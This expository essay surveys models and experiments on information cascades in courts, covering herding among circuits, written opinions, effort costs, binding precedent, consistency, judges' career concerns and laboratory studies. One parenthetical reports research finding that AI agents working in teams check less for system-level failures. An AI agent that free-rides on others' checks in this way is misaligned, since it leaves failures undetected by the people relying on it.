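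Disagreement between circuits would draw the Supreme Court's attention, but herding makes disagreement less likely. In the bell-curve example, suppose that six circuits have ruled and that the Court reviews a question only if they have split. If each circuit relied only on its own reading, they would split 88 per cent of the time, and all six would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. When each sees the earlier rulings, they split only 34 per cent of the time, and all six are wrong 8.5 per cent of the time. Herding therefore makes an unreviewed error more than a hundred times as likely, even though each court after the first is more likely to be right than it would be alone.

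The real Court isn't quite so strict, since it heard *Eastern* without a circuit split. But it did so only after declining to review the Second, Seventh and Sixth Circuits' decisions on the Act. If it had declined a fourth time, the line of six would have stood.

An appeals court judge can also use a written dissent to tell the Supreme Court that a case deserves another look, as Daughety and Reinganum propose in a later model, *Speaking Up*. Such a dissent could expose a doubtful ruling even where the circuits agree. Dissents work less well against a cascade, because a judge who finds the earlier rulings more persuasive than their own contrary reading has no reason to dissent.

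When the justices take such a case, they have to decide whether the lower courts' agreement counts as evidence. *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (Bruhl 2014) finds that the Court has no solid theory or consistent practice on this. In the bell-curve example, a justice who treated six agreeing circuits as six independent readings would put the odds that they were right at 161 to 1, when the correct figure is 6.8 to 1. The Supreme Court could then extend the cascade that its review was supposed to correct.

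Some proposed examples have lasted far longer than the Coal Act rulings. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention Cass Sunstein's suggestion that a cascade may have produced the once-common view that the US Constitution permits racial segregation. This is hard to test because judges who favoured segregation could have reached that view on their own.

### The objection from written opinions

Eric Talley's appraisal of "precedential cascades", published in the same year as Daughety and Reinganum's paper, was more sceptical. In such a cascade, a judge follows earlier judges "notwithstanding the facts of the case before her", in Talley's words (quoted by Bikhchandani and colleagues). Talley argued that the conditions for this are highly restrictive, partly because judges write opinions, which can convey much more than a result.

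In the simple model, all the cases in a line have the same right answer. Real cases are only more or less alike, which makes a cascade harder to sustain. Levy therefore treats earlier decisions as imperfect evidence, which becomes weaker if the cases differ or conditions have changed. If each court's own reading is right 70 per cent of the time and two courts have ruled for the employer, a third court with a contrary reading should follow that reading when there is more than about a 21 per cent chance that the new facts reverse the right answer. Cascades are therefore more plausible on a pure question of law, such as whether a statute is constitutional, than on a question that depends on the details of each dispute.

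If written opinions reported every court's private reading, they would prevent a lasting wrong cascade. In the same example, two courts have ruled for the employer, and a third court's own reading favours the employee. The third court still does best to rule for the employer. If its opinion also says that the judges read the statute the other way and gave way only because of the earlier decisions, the fourth court knows of two readings for the employer and one for the employee. If the fourth court's own reading also favours the employee, the evidence is tied, and it is free to rule for the employee. In the simple model without opinions, it would have followed the earlier rulings.

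If every court wrote this way, later courts could learn from every earlier reading. The gain is worthwhile even with a small number of courts. When each reading is right 70 per cent of the time, the twelfth court would be right 92 per cent of the time if it knew all twelve readings, and about 84 per cent if it knew only its own reading and the earlier rulings.

Unlike the readings in the models, an opinion can also contain an argument that the next court can check. If the third court relied on a clause that Congress has since repealed, the fourth can learn this by reading the opinion and give the ruling no weight. The result alone would not show which clause the court relied on.

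Talley's objection therefore succeeds if opinions reveal what each court would have concluded alone and later courts take that into account. Judges often have little reason to reveal this, because an opinion has to justify the result to the losing party, and admitting that they privately disagreed with the result does not help. When Selya wrote that the earlier decisions were convincing, other courts could not tell whether those decisions had changed any of the First Circuit judges' minds or only confirmed what the judges already thought.

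### When courts see only some of the reasons

Partial candour does not eliminate wrong cascades, even if some private readings keep reaching later courts. A small change to the simple model shows this. Each court still sees all the earlier rulings, but now also sees the private reading of the court immediately before it. Readings are right 70 per cent of the time, and a court whose evidence is tied follows its own reading.

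Suppose courts 1 and 2 read the statute as favoring the employer and rule that way. As before, court 3 then rules for the employer whatever its own reading. But court 4 can see court 3's reading. If courts 3 and 4 both read the statute as favoring the employee, court 4 knows of two readings on each side, so it follows its own and rules for the employee. Later courts can work out why it did so, and they start again with evenly balanced evidence. A cascade that would have been permanent has broken without any outside information.

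If at least one of courts 3 and 4 reads the statute for the employer, court 4 rules for the employer, and so does every later court. For example, court 5 may read the statute for the employee and see that court 4 did too. But court 4 ruled for the employer, which it would not have done if court 3 had also read the statute for the employee. Court 5 can therefore infer that court 3 read it for the employer. It counts three readings for the employer and two for the employee, and rules for the employer.

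Court 6 can no longer see the reading of court 3 or court 4. It knows only that they did not both favour the employee. The chance of that is 91 per cent if the employer should win and 51 per cent if the employee should, so this knowledge multiplies the odds for the employer by about 1.8. Even if courts 5 and 6 both read the statute for the employee, their readings only cancel those of courts 1 and 2, leaving odds of 1.8 to 1 in the employer's favour. Every later court faces the same calculation and reaches the same result.

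The line settles on the wrong answer if courts 1 and 2 are both wrong and courts 3 and 4 are not both right. The probability of this is 0.09 × 0.51, or 0.0459. The matching probability for the right answer is 0.49 × 0.91, or 0.4459. In every other case the courts return to where they started, so the eventual chance of a wrong line is:

**0.0459 ÷ (0.0459 + 0.4459) = 9.3 per cent**

When courts shared no readings, the rate of wrong cascades was 15.5 per cent. Seeing the previous court's reading therefore prevents about two-fifths of wrong cascades, but the rest are harder to break. Each court has more evidence to weigh against the earlier rulings, so those rulings must contain more evidence before a cascade begins. Once it begins, the extra reading no longer affects any court's decision, and later courts no longer see that reading after the next ruling comes out.

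This example understates what courts can learn, because published opinions remain available and a diligent judge could read all of them. If every opinion disclosed the court's reading and every later judge read every opinion, learning would be efficient again. The example better describes a busy court that studies the latest opinion carefully and only counts the others.

Some judges think that courts often decide by counting how other courts have ruled. In *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent*, Moukawsher, a Connecticut trial judge, criticizes rulings that report what most courts have done without explaining why it is right. Moukawsher also advises lawyers that they are more credible when they explain why a rule should be followed than when they say that most judges have followed it. In the model's terms, a ruling based only on such a count gives the next court a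 result but no private reading.

Many decisions also come without a full explanation. *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine* (Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker, 2007) covers every judicial action in a thousand federal trial-court cases and reports that only 3 per cent of orders were fully reasoned. Many of those orders must have been routine, and appeals courts explain far more of their important rulings, so the figure is of little use for judging a question like the Coal Act. But it does show that Talley's objection is strongest for published appellate opinions and much weaker for the everyday work of trial courts.

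Even a full explanation can spread a mistake if later judges borrow it without checking, as happened when a series of Illinois opinions repeated the same error. So whether opinions prevent herding depends on how judges read them as well as on what they contain.

### Opinions reduced to yes or no

Courts would not need to publish all their reasons if each opinion stated exactly how confident the court was. After two rulings for the employer, the third court in the earlier example is 93 per cent confident that the employer should win if its own reading favours the employer, and 70 per cent confident if its reading favours the employee. It rules for the employer in both cases, but the next court can infer from the stated confidence which reading it had. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people truthfully pass on such probabilities, each private reading affects the next person's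 belief, so no cascade of reported beliefs can form.

People usually say that they like a car or that a candidate will win, without giving a probability. If the third court reports only which side is probably right, it says "the employer" whether the probability is 93 per cent or 70 per cent, and the next court can't tell the difference. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the result a belief cascade, in which people's reported beliefs no longer depend on their private readings. If each person sees all the earlier reports, this model is mathematically the same as the simple model of rulings, so it goes wrong equally often.

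Later courts and lawyers often reduce an opinion to a single line. A court may explain over thirty pages that a question is close, and the next brief may cite the opinion only in a list of courts that upheld the statute. Anyone who relies on the list won't learn that the question was close.

Allowing courts a few more answers, such as "unclear", can make matters worse, as an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues shows. Suppose that courts report a number, where 1 means that the employer is right and 0 means that the employee is, and that the penalty for a report is the square of its distance from the truth. Readings are again right 70 per cent of the time. If courts may report only 0 or 1, the first court reports its reading, and others can learn from it. If they may also report one half, a court that is 70 per cent confident in the employer expects a penalty of 0.3 for reporting 1 but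 only 0.25 for reporting one half. A court that is 70 per cent confident in the employee also does best with one half. The first court therefore reports one half whatever its reading, so the second learns nothing and does the same, as does every court after that.

A finer scale can restore the benefit. If the permitted reports are 0, one third, two thirds and 1, the first court's report again reveals its reading. A cascade starts only when one side is three readings ahead instead of two, and the cascade is wrong 7.3 per cent of the time. So extra detail helps only if it separates courts whose readings differ. A court can't rule "unclear", but it can write an opinion so guarded that it would have looked much the same whichever way the judges had read the statute.

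Opinions can also leave it unclear whether a court agreed with another because of the evidence. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports a 2020 decision in which the Fifth Circuit largely followed the Eleventh on another Coal Act question, about retirees' benefits when a mining company goes bankrupt. Judge Costa described the Eleventh Circuit's ruling as persuasive authority, but also mentioned the court's "usual reluctance to create circuit splits", which is stronger in bankruptcy because the Constitution calls for uniform laws there. A later court can see both reasons in the opinion, but can't tell whether the Fifth Circuit would have ruled the same way based only on its own reading of the statute.

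## Other reasons to follow: saved effort, consistency and reputation

Judge Costa's reluctance to create a circuit split would have been a reason to follow the Eleventh Circuit even if it had been wrong. Judges may also follow earlier rulings to save work, but wanting to look capable can lead them to contradict those rulings.

### Copying to save work

The simple cascade model assumes that a private reading takes the judge no effort. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider the case where it does. Suppose the effort of studying the statute is equivalent to 1 per cent of the value of a correct ruling, and readings are right 70 per cent of the time. The first judge would otherwise be guessing, so studying the statute raises the chance of a correct ruling from 50 to 70 per cent and is well worth the effort.

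The second judge sees a ruling for the employer that is 70 per cent reliable. If the second judge studied the statute and agreed, the ruling would be the same. If the second judge disagreed, the two readings would cancel out, and either ruling would be equally good. Studying the statute therefore can't improve the second ruling, so the second judge copies the first. The third judge can work this out and does the same, as does every later judge.

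The whole line now rests on one reading and is right 70 per cent of the time, however long it gets. When readings were free, the figure was 84.5 per cent. The judges are no less accurate than if each had decided alone, and all but the first have saved themselves some work. But each ignores the value that a fresh reading would have for later courts, so they free-ride on the first judge's investigation. (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar pattern in AI agents, which check less for system-level failures when they work in teams.)

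The result is less extreme when judges differ in accuracy, because a second judge who was much more accurate than the first would still study the statute. In the richer models that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, several judges may study it before the rest stop doing so. But even where all judges would eventually reach the truth if studying took no effort, a small amount of effort is enough to prevent this, unless the effort is arbitrarily close to zero for some judges.

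The same applies to the effort of reading other courts' opinions. Suppose everyone can see earlier results, but finding out the reasons for one takes effort. As the results become more reliable, it eventually makes sense to follow the latest one without looking at the reasons, and wrong cascades are possible again. Talley's argument that written opinions prevent cascades therefore depends on busy judges continuing to read them when they already expect to agree.

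Copying can also make judges less accurate than they would be alone. Suppose the second judge knows the first ruling only from a summary, which reports the result correctly nine times out of ten. A judge who follows the summary is right 66 per cent of the time. Studying the statute would raise that only to 70 per cent, so a judge who thinks a gain of 4 percentage points isn't worth the effort will rely on the summary. Without the summary, the same judge would have studied the statute.

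When earlier rulings take effort to find, the first few judges can end up relying on their own readings, which gives later judges more evidence to draw on. Shadmehr, Shahshahani and Cameron (2022) point out in *Coordination and Innovation in Judiciaries* that until fairly recently, judges did not have ready access to decisions from outside their own jurisdictions. Legal databases may therefore have made each judge better informed while reducing the number of independent readings in the record.

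### Who pays for the evidence that breaks a cascade

A single public study can break a cascade, but someone has to do it. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) models judges who get a private reading without effort and can also put effort into a public investigation. The investigation may produce conclusive proof of one answer, but if it doesn't, the question usually stays open.

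For example, suppose an archive opens after two courts have ruled for the employer. A search has an even chance of finding proof if the employee is right, and will find nothing if the employer is right. The effort of a search offsets a tenth of the value of a correct ruling.

If the third judge reads the statute as favouring the employee, the judge puts the chance that the employee is right at 30 per cent. A search then has a 15 per cent chance of turning a wrong ruling into a correct one, which justifies the effort. If the judge reads the statute as favouring the employer, the judge puts the chance that the employee is right at only 7 per cent and doesn't search.

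Later judges can see that the third judge didn't search, and can infer why. Even if the fourth judge reads the statute as favouring the employee, the chance that the employee is right is now only 15.5 per cent, so a search has less than an 8 per cent chance of helping. The fourth judge therefore doesn't search, and neither does any later judge. If the employee is right, there is a 30 per cent chance that the third judge misreads the statute and nobody ever finds the proof in the archive.

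If the third judge does search and finds nothing, other judges' estimate that the employee is right rises slightly, from 15.5 to 17.6 per cent. They learn that the search failed, which counts against the employee, but also that the third judge's reading was for the employee, which counts for more.

Professional credit for a discovery gives judges a second motive to search, which can make a search worthwhile even for a judge who would rule the same way whatever it found. However, the credit matters most to judges who expect to find something, and few do when a wrong line of rulings has made the proof seem unlikely to exist. Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that if every search has the same positive cost and a successful search is conclusive, only finitely many searches take place. After the last one, a wrong cascade can last forever.

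### How binding precedent affects effort

Chen and Eraslan compare how hard a judge works when precedent binds and when it doesn't. Each case in their model is a number, such as the length of a non-compete clause. The judge wants to allow clauses up to the longest length that is good for society and strike down anything longer, but at first knows only the range in which that limit lies. The judge can spend a fixed amount of effort investigating and learn the limit exactly. Otherwise the judge has to guess, and a wrong ruling does more harm the further the clause is from the limit.

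The state of precedent consists of the longest clause the judge has allowed and the shortest the judge has struck down. Suppose the right limit is between two and eight years, and the judge has allowed a four-year clause and struck down a six-year one. If precedent binds, the judge must allow any clause of up to four years, must strike down any of six years or more, and is free to decide only the cases in between. If the judge then investigates and learns that the right limit is three years, the judge must still allow clauses of between three and four years. Without binding precedent, the judge could correct the mistake in the next case.

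Investigating is most useful for clauses of medium length, where a guess is most likely to do serious harm. In one of Chen and Eraslan's examples, rescaled to fit these figures, a judge who is free to depart from precedent investigates any clause between about 3.1 and 6.9 years. If precedent binds, the judge investigates a wider range of clauses at first, because a bad guess would have to stand. But each guess narrows the range of open cases, which makes knowing the right limit less useful. In this example, if the judge keeps guessing, eventually no case is worth investigating.

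Whether binding precedent leads to better rulings depends on how much effort an investigation takes. Chen and Eraslan measure social welfare by the harm from wrong rulings and leave out the judge's effort. Their comparison uses a simpler version of the model with two equally common kinds of clause, short and long. The right limit is equally likely to be below both lengths, between them or above both, so a judge who guesses allows short clauses and strikes down long ones.

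Suppose a wrong ruling on a short clause does 1 unit of harm and a wrong ruling on a long one does 2, and harm in each period counts 90 per cent as much as harm in the period before. The table shows the total expected harm to society.

| Cost of investigating | Harm if precedent does not bind | Harm if precedent binds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 to 4.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4.8 to 5.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
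| Above 5.2 | 5 | 5 |

When an investigation costs 4, a judge who isn't bound by precedent waits for a long clause before investigating, and may make a few wrong rulings on short ones in the meantime. A judge who will be bound investigates the first case of either kind and so makes no wrong rulings.

When an investigation costs 5, neither judge investigates a short clause. The judge who isn't bound by precedent still investigates when a long clause comes up, and gets every later case right. The bound judge must by then keep allowing short clauses, which makes the answer less useful, and so never investigates. The harm from binding precedent in the third row of the table is therefore much larger than the benefit in the second.

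Binding precedent is better only up to a certain cost, and that limit is higher when a wrong ruling can do more harm. Chen and Eraslan therefore expect binding precedent to work best for important decisions. They note that higher courts' rulings, which are usually more important, are also more binding.

Chen and Eraslan's main model has one judge who decides every case and cares about future ones. Binding precedent would not make a judge who cared only about the present case work harder, and society would be left with the errors. Real courts have many judges, who can also free-ride on one another's investigations. They report that their main results hold in numerical analysis when successive judges have the same goals and care about later rulings. If judges have different ideologies, one may use a binding ruling to constrain the others.

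Judges in this model learn nothing about the right limit unless they choose to investigate. Cameron and Kornhauser, in *Learning the Law Together*, assume instead that a judge learns something about the best rule from hearing cases, and in their model the law converges on that rule. It converges faster when litigants change their behaviour in response to earlier rulings, because more of the cases then provide new information.

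### Agreeing with other courts

Judges may also want to rule as other courts will, so that people in similar situations get similar treatment. Shadmehr and colleagues model this by adapting an economic framework from Morris and Shin's *Social value of public information* (2002). Two judges of equal rank each choose a position on a line of possible doctrines. One position is correct, but neither judge knows which. Each has some private information about which is correct, and both can see a public source, such as a well-known judge's opinion.

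A judge in this model loses something by being far from the correct position and something by being far from the other judge. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on agreeing with the other judge, and 1 − *r* is the weight on being correct. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more reliable source has a higher precision. If the public source has precision α and each private reading has precision β, the judges give the public source this much weight:

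**α ÷ [α + (1 − *r*)β]**

The private reading gets the remaining weight. If *r* is 0, each source's weight depends only on its reliability, so two equally precise sources get one half each. If *r* is 0.5, the weight on the public source in that case rises from one half to two-thirds.

The weight on the public source rises because that source helps a judge predict the other judge's ruling. Suppose that the two sources are equally precise, *r* is 0.5, and the first judge expects the second to weight them equally. The first judge can see the public source but not the second judge's private reading, so the first judge's best weight on the public source is 5/8. If the second judge expects the first to use that weight, the second judge's best weight is 21/32. Each further round of this reasoning raises the weight by less, and it approaches two-thirds.

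These two judges have an average squared error 11 per cent larger than judges who care only about being correct, but the average squared distance between their rulings is 56 per cent smaller. Both still use their private readings, so this is not a cascade. An outsider who saw their exact positions could work out what each judge had privately concluded. This would be harder in practice because a court often just accepts or rejects a doctrine.

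Old precedents are also public, so judges who value consistency give them too much weight. The law may then change slowly even when many judges have come to doubt it. A new opinion can overcome this inertia if every judge knows that the others have read it too.

Shadmehr and colleagues illustrate this with *Javins v. First National Realty*, a 1970 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court had to decide whether a landlord who had failed to keep the premises habitable could evict tenants for not paying rent. Older law treated a lease mainly as a transfer of land, so tenants owed rent whatever the state of the building. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that people who rent a modern apartment are paying for heat, light and working plumbing, and that courts should treat a lease like any other contract. If the landlord didn't provide a habitable home, the tenant could use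 that as a defence against eviction.

Wright was already nationally known for ordering the desegregation of public institutions in New Orleans. *Javins* didn't bind state courts, but courts around the country soon adopted its rule, often citing the case, and the decision is still well regarded.

The other main example went badly. In *United States v. Garcia* (2007), the Seventh Circuit had to decide whether tracking a car with a GPS device is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment. If it is, the police need a warrant or at least some grounds for suspicion. The closest Supreme Court precedent, from 1983, had allowed the police to follow a car with a radio beeper, but left open what the rule would be if technology made mass surveillance possible. Judge Richard Posner, one of the best-known judges in the country, wrote for a unanimous panel that GPS tracking was not a search.

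Every state appellate court that later decided the Fourth Amendment question agreed with Posner's opinion, as did every federal court except the D.C. Circuit, which disagreed in 2010. According to Shadmehr and colleagues, all of the courts that agreed cited the opinion, and some mentioned Posner by name. In 2012, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *United States v. Jones* that the police had carried out a search.

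Neither example shows that judges followed because they wanted to agree with one another. They may have thought Wright and Posner were probably right, which is the motive in the cascade models, or they may have found the arguments convincing. The courts in the GPS cases had also read the same beeper decision, so they could have made the same mistake without Posner's opinion. Shadmehr and colleagues accept that the effect of that opinion can't be estimated precisely.

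### Why a prominent judge may say nothing

A famous judge who cares only about correct law may prefer to stay silent, or to decide a case on narrow grounds, if other judges will give the opinion too much weight. Suppose that *r* is 0.75 and that the famous judge's view is a quarter as precise as an ordinary judge's private reading. The others should give it a weight of one-fifth, which would reduce their average squared error by 20 per cent. But because they want to agree with each other, they give it a weight of one-half, and their error is 25 per cent higher than if the famous judge had said nothing.

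A prominent judge who cared more about uniformity than about getting the law right would give an opinion, since even a poor one brings the other judges closer together. Shadmehr and colleagues therefore conclude that the prominent judges who care most about getting the law right are the most likely to stay silent.

The conditions for this are quite restrictive. *Social Value of Public Information* (Svensson, 2006) examines Morris and Shin's original model, which economists had used to argue that central banks might do harm by publishing too much. If the aim is accuracy, silence is better only when *r* is above 0.5 and the public source is less precise than a private reading. When *r* is 0.75, for instance, the famous judge should speak if their view is more than half as precise as an ordinary judge's. In the earlier example, where *r* was 0.5, any informative opinion would have helped. So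 the argument for silence doesn't apply to a famous judge who is at least as well informed as everyone else.

The model could apply to a new issue that the famous judge has hardly studied. Shadmehr and colleagues cite a 1983 bankruptcy case in which Judge Henry Friendly of the Second Circuit, whom many lawyers regarded as the greatest judge of the time, declined to give lower courts the guidance they wanted. Friendly thought it "better to fail in this respect" than to give guidance before seeing a range of cases, hearing the arguments and reading scholars' views. That fits the model, but a cautious judge would say the same without worrying that others would overreact. Becoming well informed also takes work, which gives a prominent judge another reason to wait.

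### Judges who want to look able

Judges may also care about their reputations, either for prestige or in the hope of promotion, and this could lead them to follow precedent. Landes and Posner suggested in 1976 that judges follow precedent to avoid the unpleasantness of being reversed. Levy, however, finds that wanting to look able can make judges less likely to follow it.

In Levy's model, a judge's ability is the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that their private reading is right. Only the judge knows it. Earlier rulings favour one answer and have a known reliability. The judge rules, and the losing party then decides whether to pay for an appeal. If it does, the higher court finds the right answer. An evaluator, such as a committee that chooses judges for promotion, sees the ruling and the result of any appeal, and uses them to estimate the judge's ability. The judge wants that estimate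 to be as high as possible.

Suppose the earlier rulings are 90 per cent reliable. Without appeals, a judge who cared only about being right would not contradict them unless the judge's own readings were right more than 90 per cent of the time. Contradicting them would therefore be a sign of great ability, which would give less able judges a reason to do it too. As more of them did so, the sign would become weaker, until the gain in reputation no longer justified the risk of being shown to be wrong.

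Levy calculates that if judges' abilities are evenly spread, every judge who is right more than 62.5 per cent of the time follows their private reading of a case when it conflicts with earlier rulings, however reliable those rulings are. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time would therefore contradict such rulings even if they were 90 per cent reliable, although the judge's decision would then have only a 21 per cent chance of being correct.

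Appeals discourage judges from contradicting earlier rulings. Losing parties are more likely to appeal against these rulings, which are more likely to be wrong. Contradicting is therefore riskier for less able judges, while following is relatively safe because fewer parties appeal and the evaluator learns less about the judge.

Levy therefore concludes that judges have better incentives when deciding cases if outsiders who learn the right answer only from appeals, rather than senior judges, choose whom to promote. Senior judges may be able to tell whether a ruling was right even if nobody appealed. Following precedent then no longer safely hides a lack of ability, so judges contradict earlier rulings even more often. Levy doesn't examine which kind of evaluator would be better at picking out able judges.

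Binding precedent makes the problem worse in this model. Levy models it as a higher court that sometimes reverses correct rulings because they contradict precedent. A reversal is then weaker evidence that the judge was wrong, so it damages the judge's reputation less, and more judges are willing to risk one. In Chen and Eraslan's model, binding precedent has no such effect because the judge cannot depart from it.

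Levy counts these extra contradictions as a loss, but considers only one case at a time. They may help later courts, because an ambitious judge of reasonable ability rules on a private reading of the case even when others are in a cascade, and so adds evidence to the record. Bikhchandani and colleagues make a similar point about overconfident people, who rely too much on their own information but can end a wrong cascade. Wrong decisions that harm the parties in one case may therefore lead to better rulings in later cases.

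### Telling these motives from a cascade

Researchers can't distinguish these motives from a cascade just by observing that judges rule the same way, so they need to look at what makes judges more or less likely to follow earlier rulings.

If judges follow precedent to save effort, they should do so more when their caseloads are heavy, and their opinions should add fewer arguments and sources to those in earlier opinions. In the basic cascade model, each judge still forms a private reading, so caseload should make no difference. Chen and Eraslan's model also predicts that the first judges to decide a question will investigate more when their rulings will bind later judges, and that later judges will investigate less. The length of an opinion might be a rough measure of how much the judge investigated, although an easy question can also produce a short opinion.

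A wish for consistency should matter most in fields where differences between courts cause the most trouble, such as bankruptcy. It should also give famous judges more followers than equally accurate but lesser-known judges, whereas in a cascade only accuracy should count. But famous judges may also be more accurate, so researchers would need a separate measure of accuracy, such as how often a higher court reverses each judge.

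The two motives should also lead to different responses to new evidence. Judges in a cascade should return to their own readings when a good enough contrary study appears. Judges who want uniformity may wait until they expect others to change too, and then change together when a prominent court does.

If career concerns influence judges, those who still have a chance of promotion should contradict earlier rulings more often than other judges. Levy predicts that judges who contradict earlier rulings and are upheld on appeal will be the most likely to be promoted, and those who follow earlier rulings and are reversed the least likely.

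Levy's ambitious judges should also be wrong more often when they contradict earlier rulings than judges who want only to be right. Suppose again that earlier rulings are 90 per cent reliable and abilities are evenly spread. Without appeals, judges who wanted only to be right would be correct in 68 per cent of the cases where they contradicted earlier rulings, and Levy's ambitious judges in less than a third. A gap this large could show up in reversal rates, but those rates cover only the rulings that losing parties choose to appeal, and these parties are more likely to appeal when they think the judge was wrong.

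## Experiments on whether people and judges follow earlier decisions

Court records seldom show whether a judge set aside their own view of a case to follow earlier decisions. Experimenters can test for this by giving each participant private information and observing whether they act on it, or by giving two groups of judges the same case with different precedents and comparing the rulings.

### Guessing urns in turn

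In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) turned the simple cascade model into a game with two urns. Urn A holds two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and urn B holds two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters chose an urn at random without revealing which. Each participant in turn drew a ball from the chosen urn, put it back and announced a guess about which urn it was. Participants heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball. They earned money for correct guesses.

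In this game, each participant privately draws a ball that indicates the correct urn two times in three. After two guesses of A, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A for a third participant who draws a *b*, so that participant should join the cascade and guess A. In the main version of the game, the earlier guesses made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn because the first balls were misleading. If everyone played as the model assumes and followed their own ball when the evidence was tied, one cascade in five would be wrong.

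Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and also found cascades. They added a version that rewarded participants for conforming, to imitate proceedings in which people have a reason to make their reports agree. Substantial cascades formed again. These participants had two reasons to follow earlier decisions, much like a judge who wants both to be right and to keep the law uniform.

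These results show that ordinary people set aside private information when others' choices outweigh it, but they don't show that people reason as they do in the model. Someone who counted the guesses for each urn would usually make the same choice as someone who used Bayes' rule, just as naive and rational judges give the same rulings in the simple model.

### Whether people follow often enough

In the model, people follow others exactly when doing so improves their chance of being right. Real participants make mistakes, which makes their choices less informative, so the model can't show when following them is the better choice. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) uses the results of 13 experiments to determine this. It groups together participants who had the same private signal and saw the same earlier choices. If the signal was wrong more than half the time in a group,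 its members would have done better to choose against their signal.

When following others would have earned them more, participants failed to do so in most cases. The average participant went against a private signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would do so at anything above even odds. In the urn game, after two matching guesses, someone who draws a contrary ball can justify odds of at most 2 to 1 that the ball is misleading, so the average participant would hardly ever have joined a cascade at the first opportunity.

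Part of that result came from the way Weizsäcker measured it. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment with the same main title, point out that he estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the true figure was known. Many situations came up only a few times, so these estimates could be far off. In four of the experimental set-ups, the estimates implied that the first person in line, who had only their own signal to go on, might do better by contradicting it.

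To see how much this mattered, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues calculated how imaginary players would score if they judged the odds correctly but sometimes made mistakes, less often when a mistake would lose them more money. Fairly careful players of this kind make the right choice 88 per cent of the time when following earns more. The older measure gave them only 61 per cent, so it made unbiased people look biased.

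They then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. About 95 per cent of the data were the same as Weizsäcker's. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in the original analysis. When their own signal was the better guide, they made the right choice 92 per cent of the time. The odds at which the average participant abandoned their own signal to follow others fell to about 1.6 to 1.

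The mistakes also cost participants fairly little money. Participants earned 87 per cent of what they could have in cases where they should have followed others, and 93 per cent in cases where they should have followed their own signal. Many of the errors must have come in close calls, where the wrong choice reduces earnings only slightly.

People do lean towards their own information, though less than Weizsäcker thought. This makes real cascades less stable than those in the model, because participants who follow their own signals reveal them. On average, participants made the opposite error from Eyster and Rabin's naive followers, who give too much weight to earlier choices. But most of these games record only a choice between two options, so they can't show whether people who joined a long line of agreeing choices became far too confident in it, which is the main danger of naive counting.

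Experience doesn't necessarily stop people from following other people's mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices instead of their own signals. Unlike traders and students, judges have a professional duty to consider earlier decisions, which might make them follow more readily.

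### An appeal with two precedents and two defendants

The best-known experiment with judges suggests otherwise. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The judges read invented briefs that focused on one easy-to-understand question of law. The experiment varied a weak precedent and, separately, legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant.

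The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who affirmed the decision under appeal differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, however, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

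With so few judges, however, "no detectable effect" rules out very little. Suppose an experimenter splits the judges into two equal groups, shows each group a different precedent, and about half of all the judges affirm. The table gives the margin of error for the difference between the groups' affirmance rates, and the chance that a standard statistical test would detect a real difference of 20 or 9 percentage points.

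| Number of judges | Margin of error (percentage points) | Chance of detecting a 20-point effect | Chance of detecting a 9-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | ±35 | 21% | 8% |
| 61 | ±25 | 36% | 11% |
| 200 | ±14 | 82% | 25% |
| 389 | ±10 | 98% | 43% |

An experiment with 32 judges would probably miss the effect of a precedent that changed one ruling in five, though an effect of that size would be very important to litigants. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a very large difference can be distinguished from chance. The true effect of the defendant's characteristics may therefore be well below 45 points.

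In a preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They varied which law applied, whether that law was a firm rule or a looser standard, and which side deserved sympathy. Sympathy had no detectable effect, and they found at best weak evidence that the law itself made a difference.

That second result makes it harder to interpret the failure to find an effect of precedent. Few people believe that judges ignore the governing law in ordinary cases. If an experiment of this kind can barely detect the law's influence, it may have failed to detect the influence of a weak precedent because the sample was small, or because the case was close enough for judges to justify either result.

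A larger experiment leaves less room for this explanation. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and several colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and choose a prison sentence. Each judge saw a precedent that went against, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. The computer also varied how sympathetic the defendant was. To test for anchoring, the influence of a previously seen number on a later judgment, it varied whether the judge saw a short, medium or long prison sentence beforehand.

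The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The best estimate was smaller than the effects of the defendant's personal attributes and of the sentence the judges had seen, and the data ruled out an effect much larger than those. The effect of precedent did not differ between judges in common-law countries, where precedent is officially a source of law, and judges in civil-law countries, where codes and statutes are supposed to come first. The judges' use of the documents and their written reasons varied by country, but not by legal tradition.

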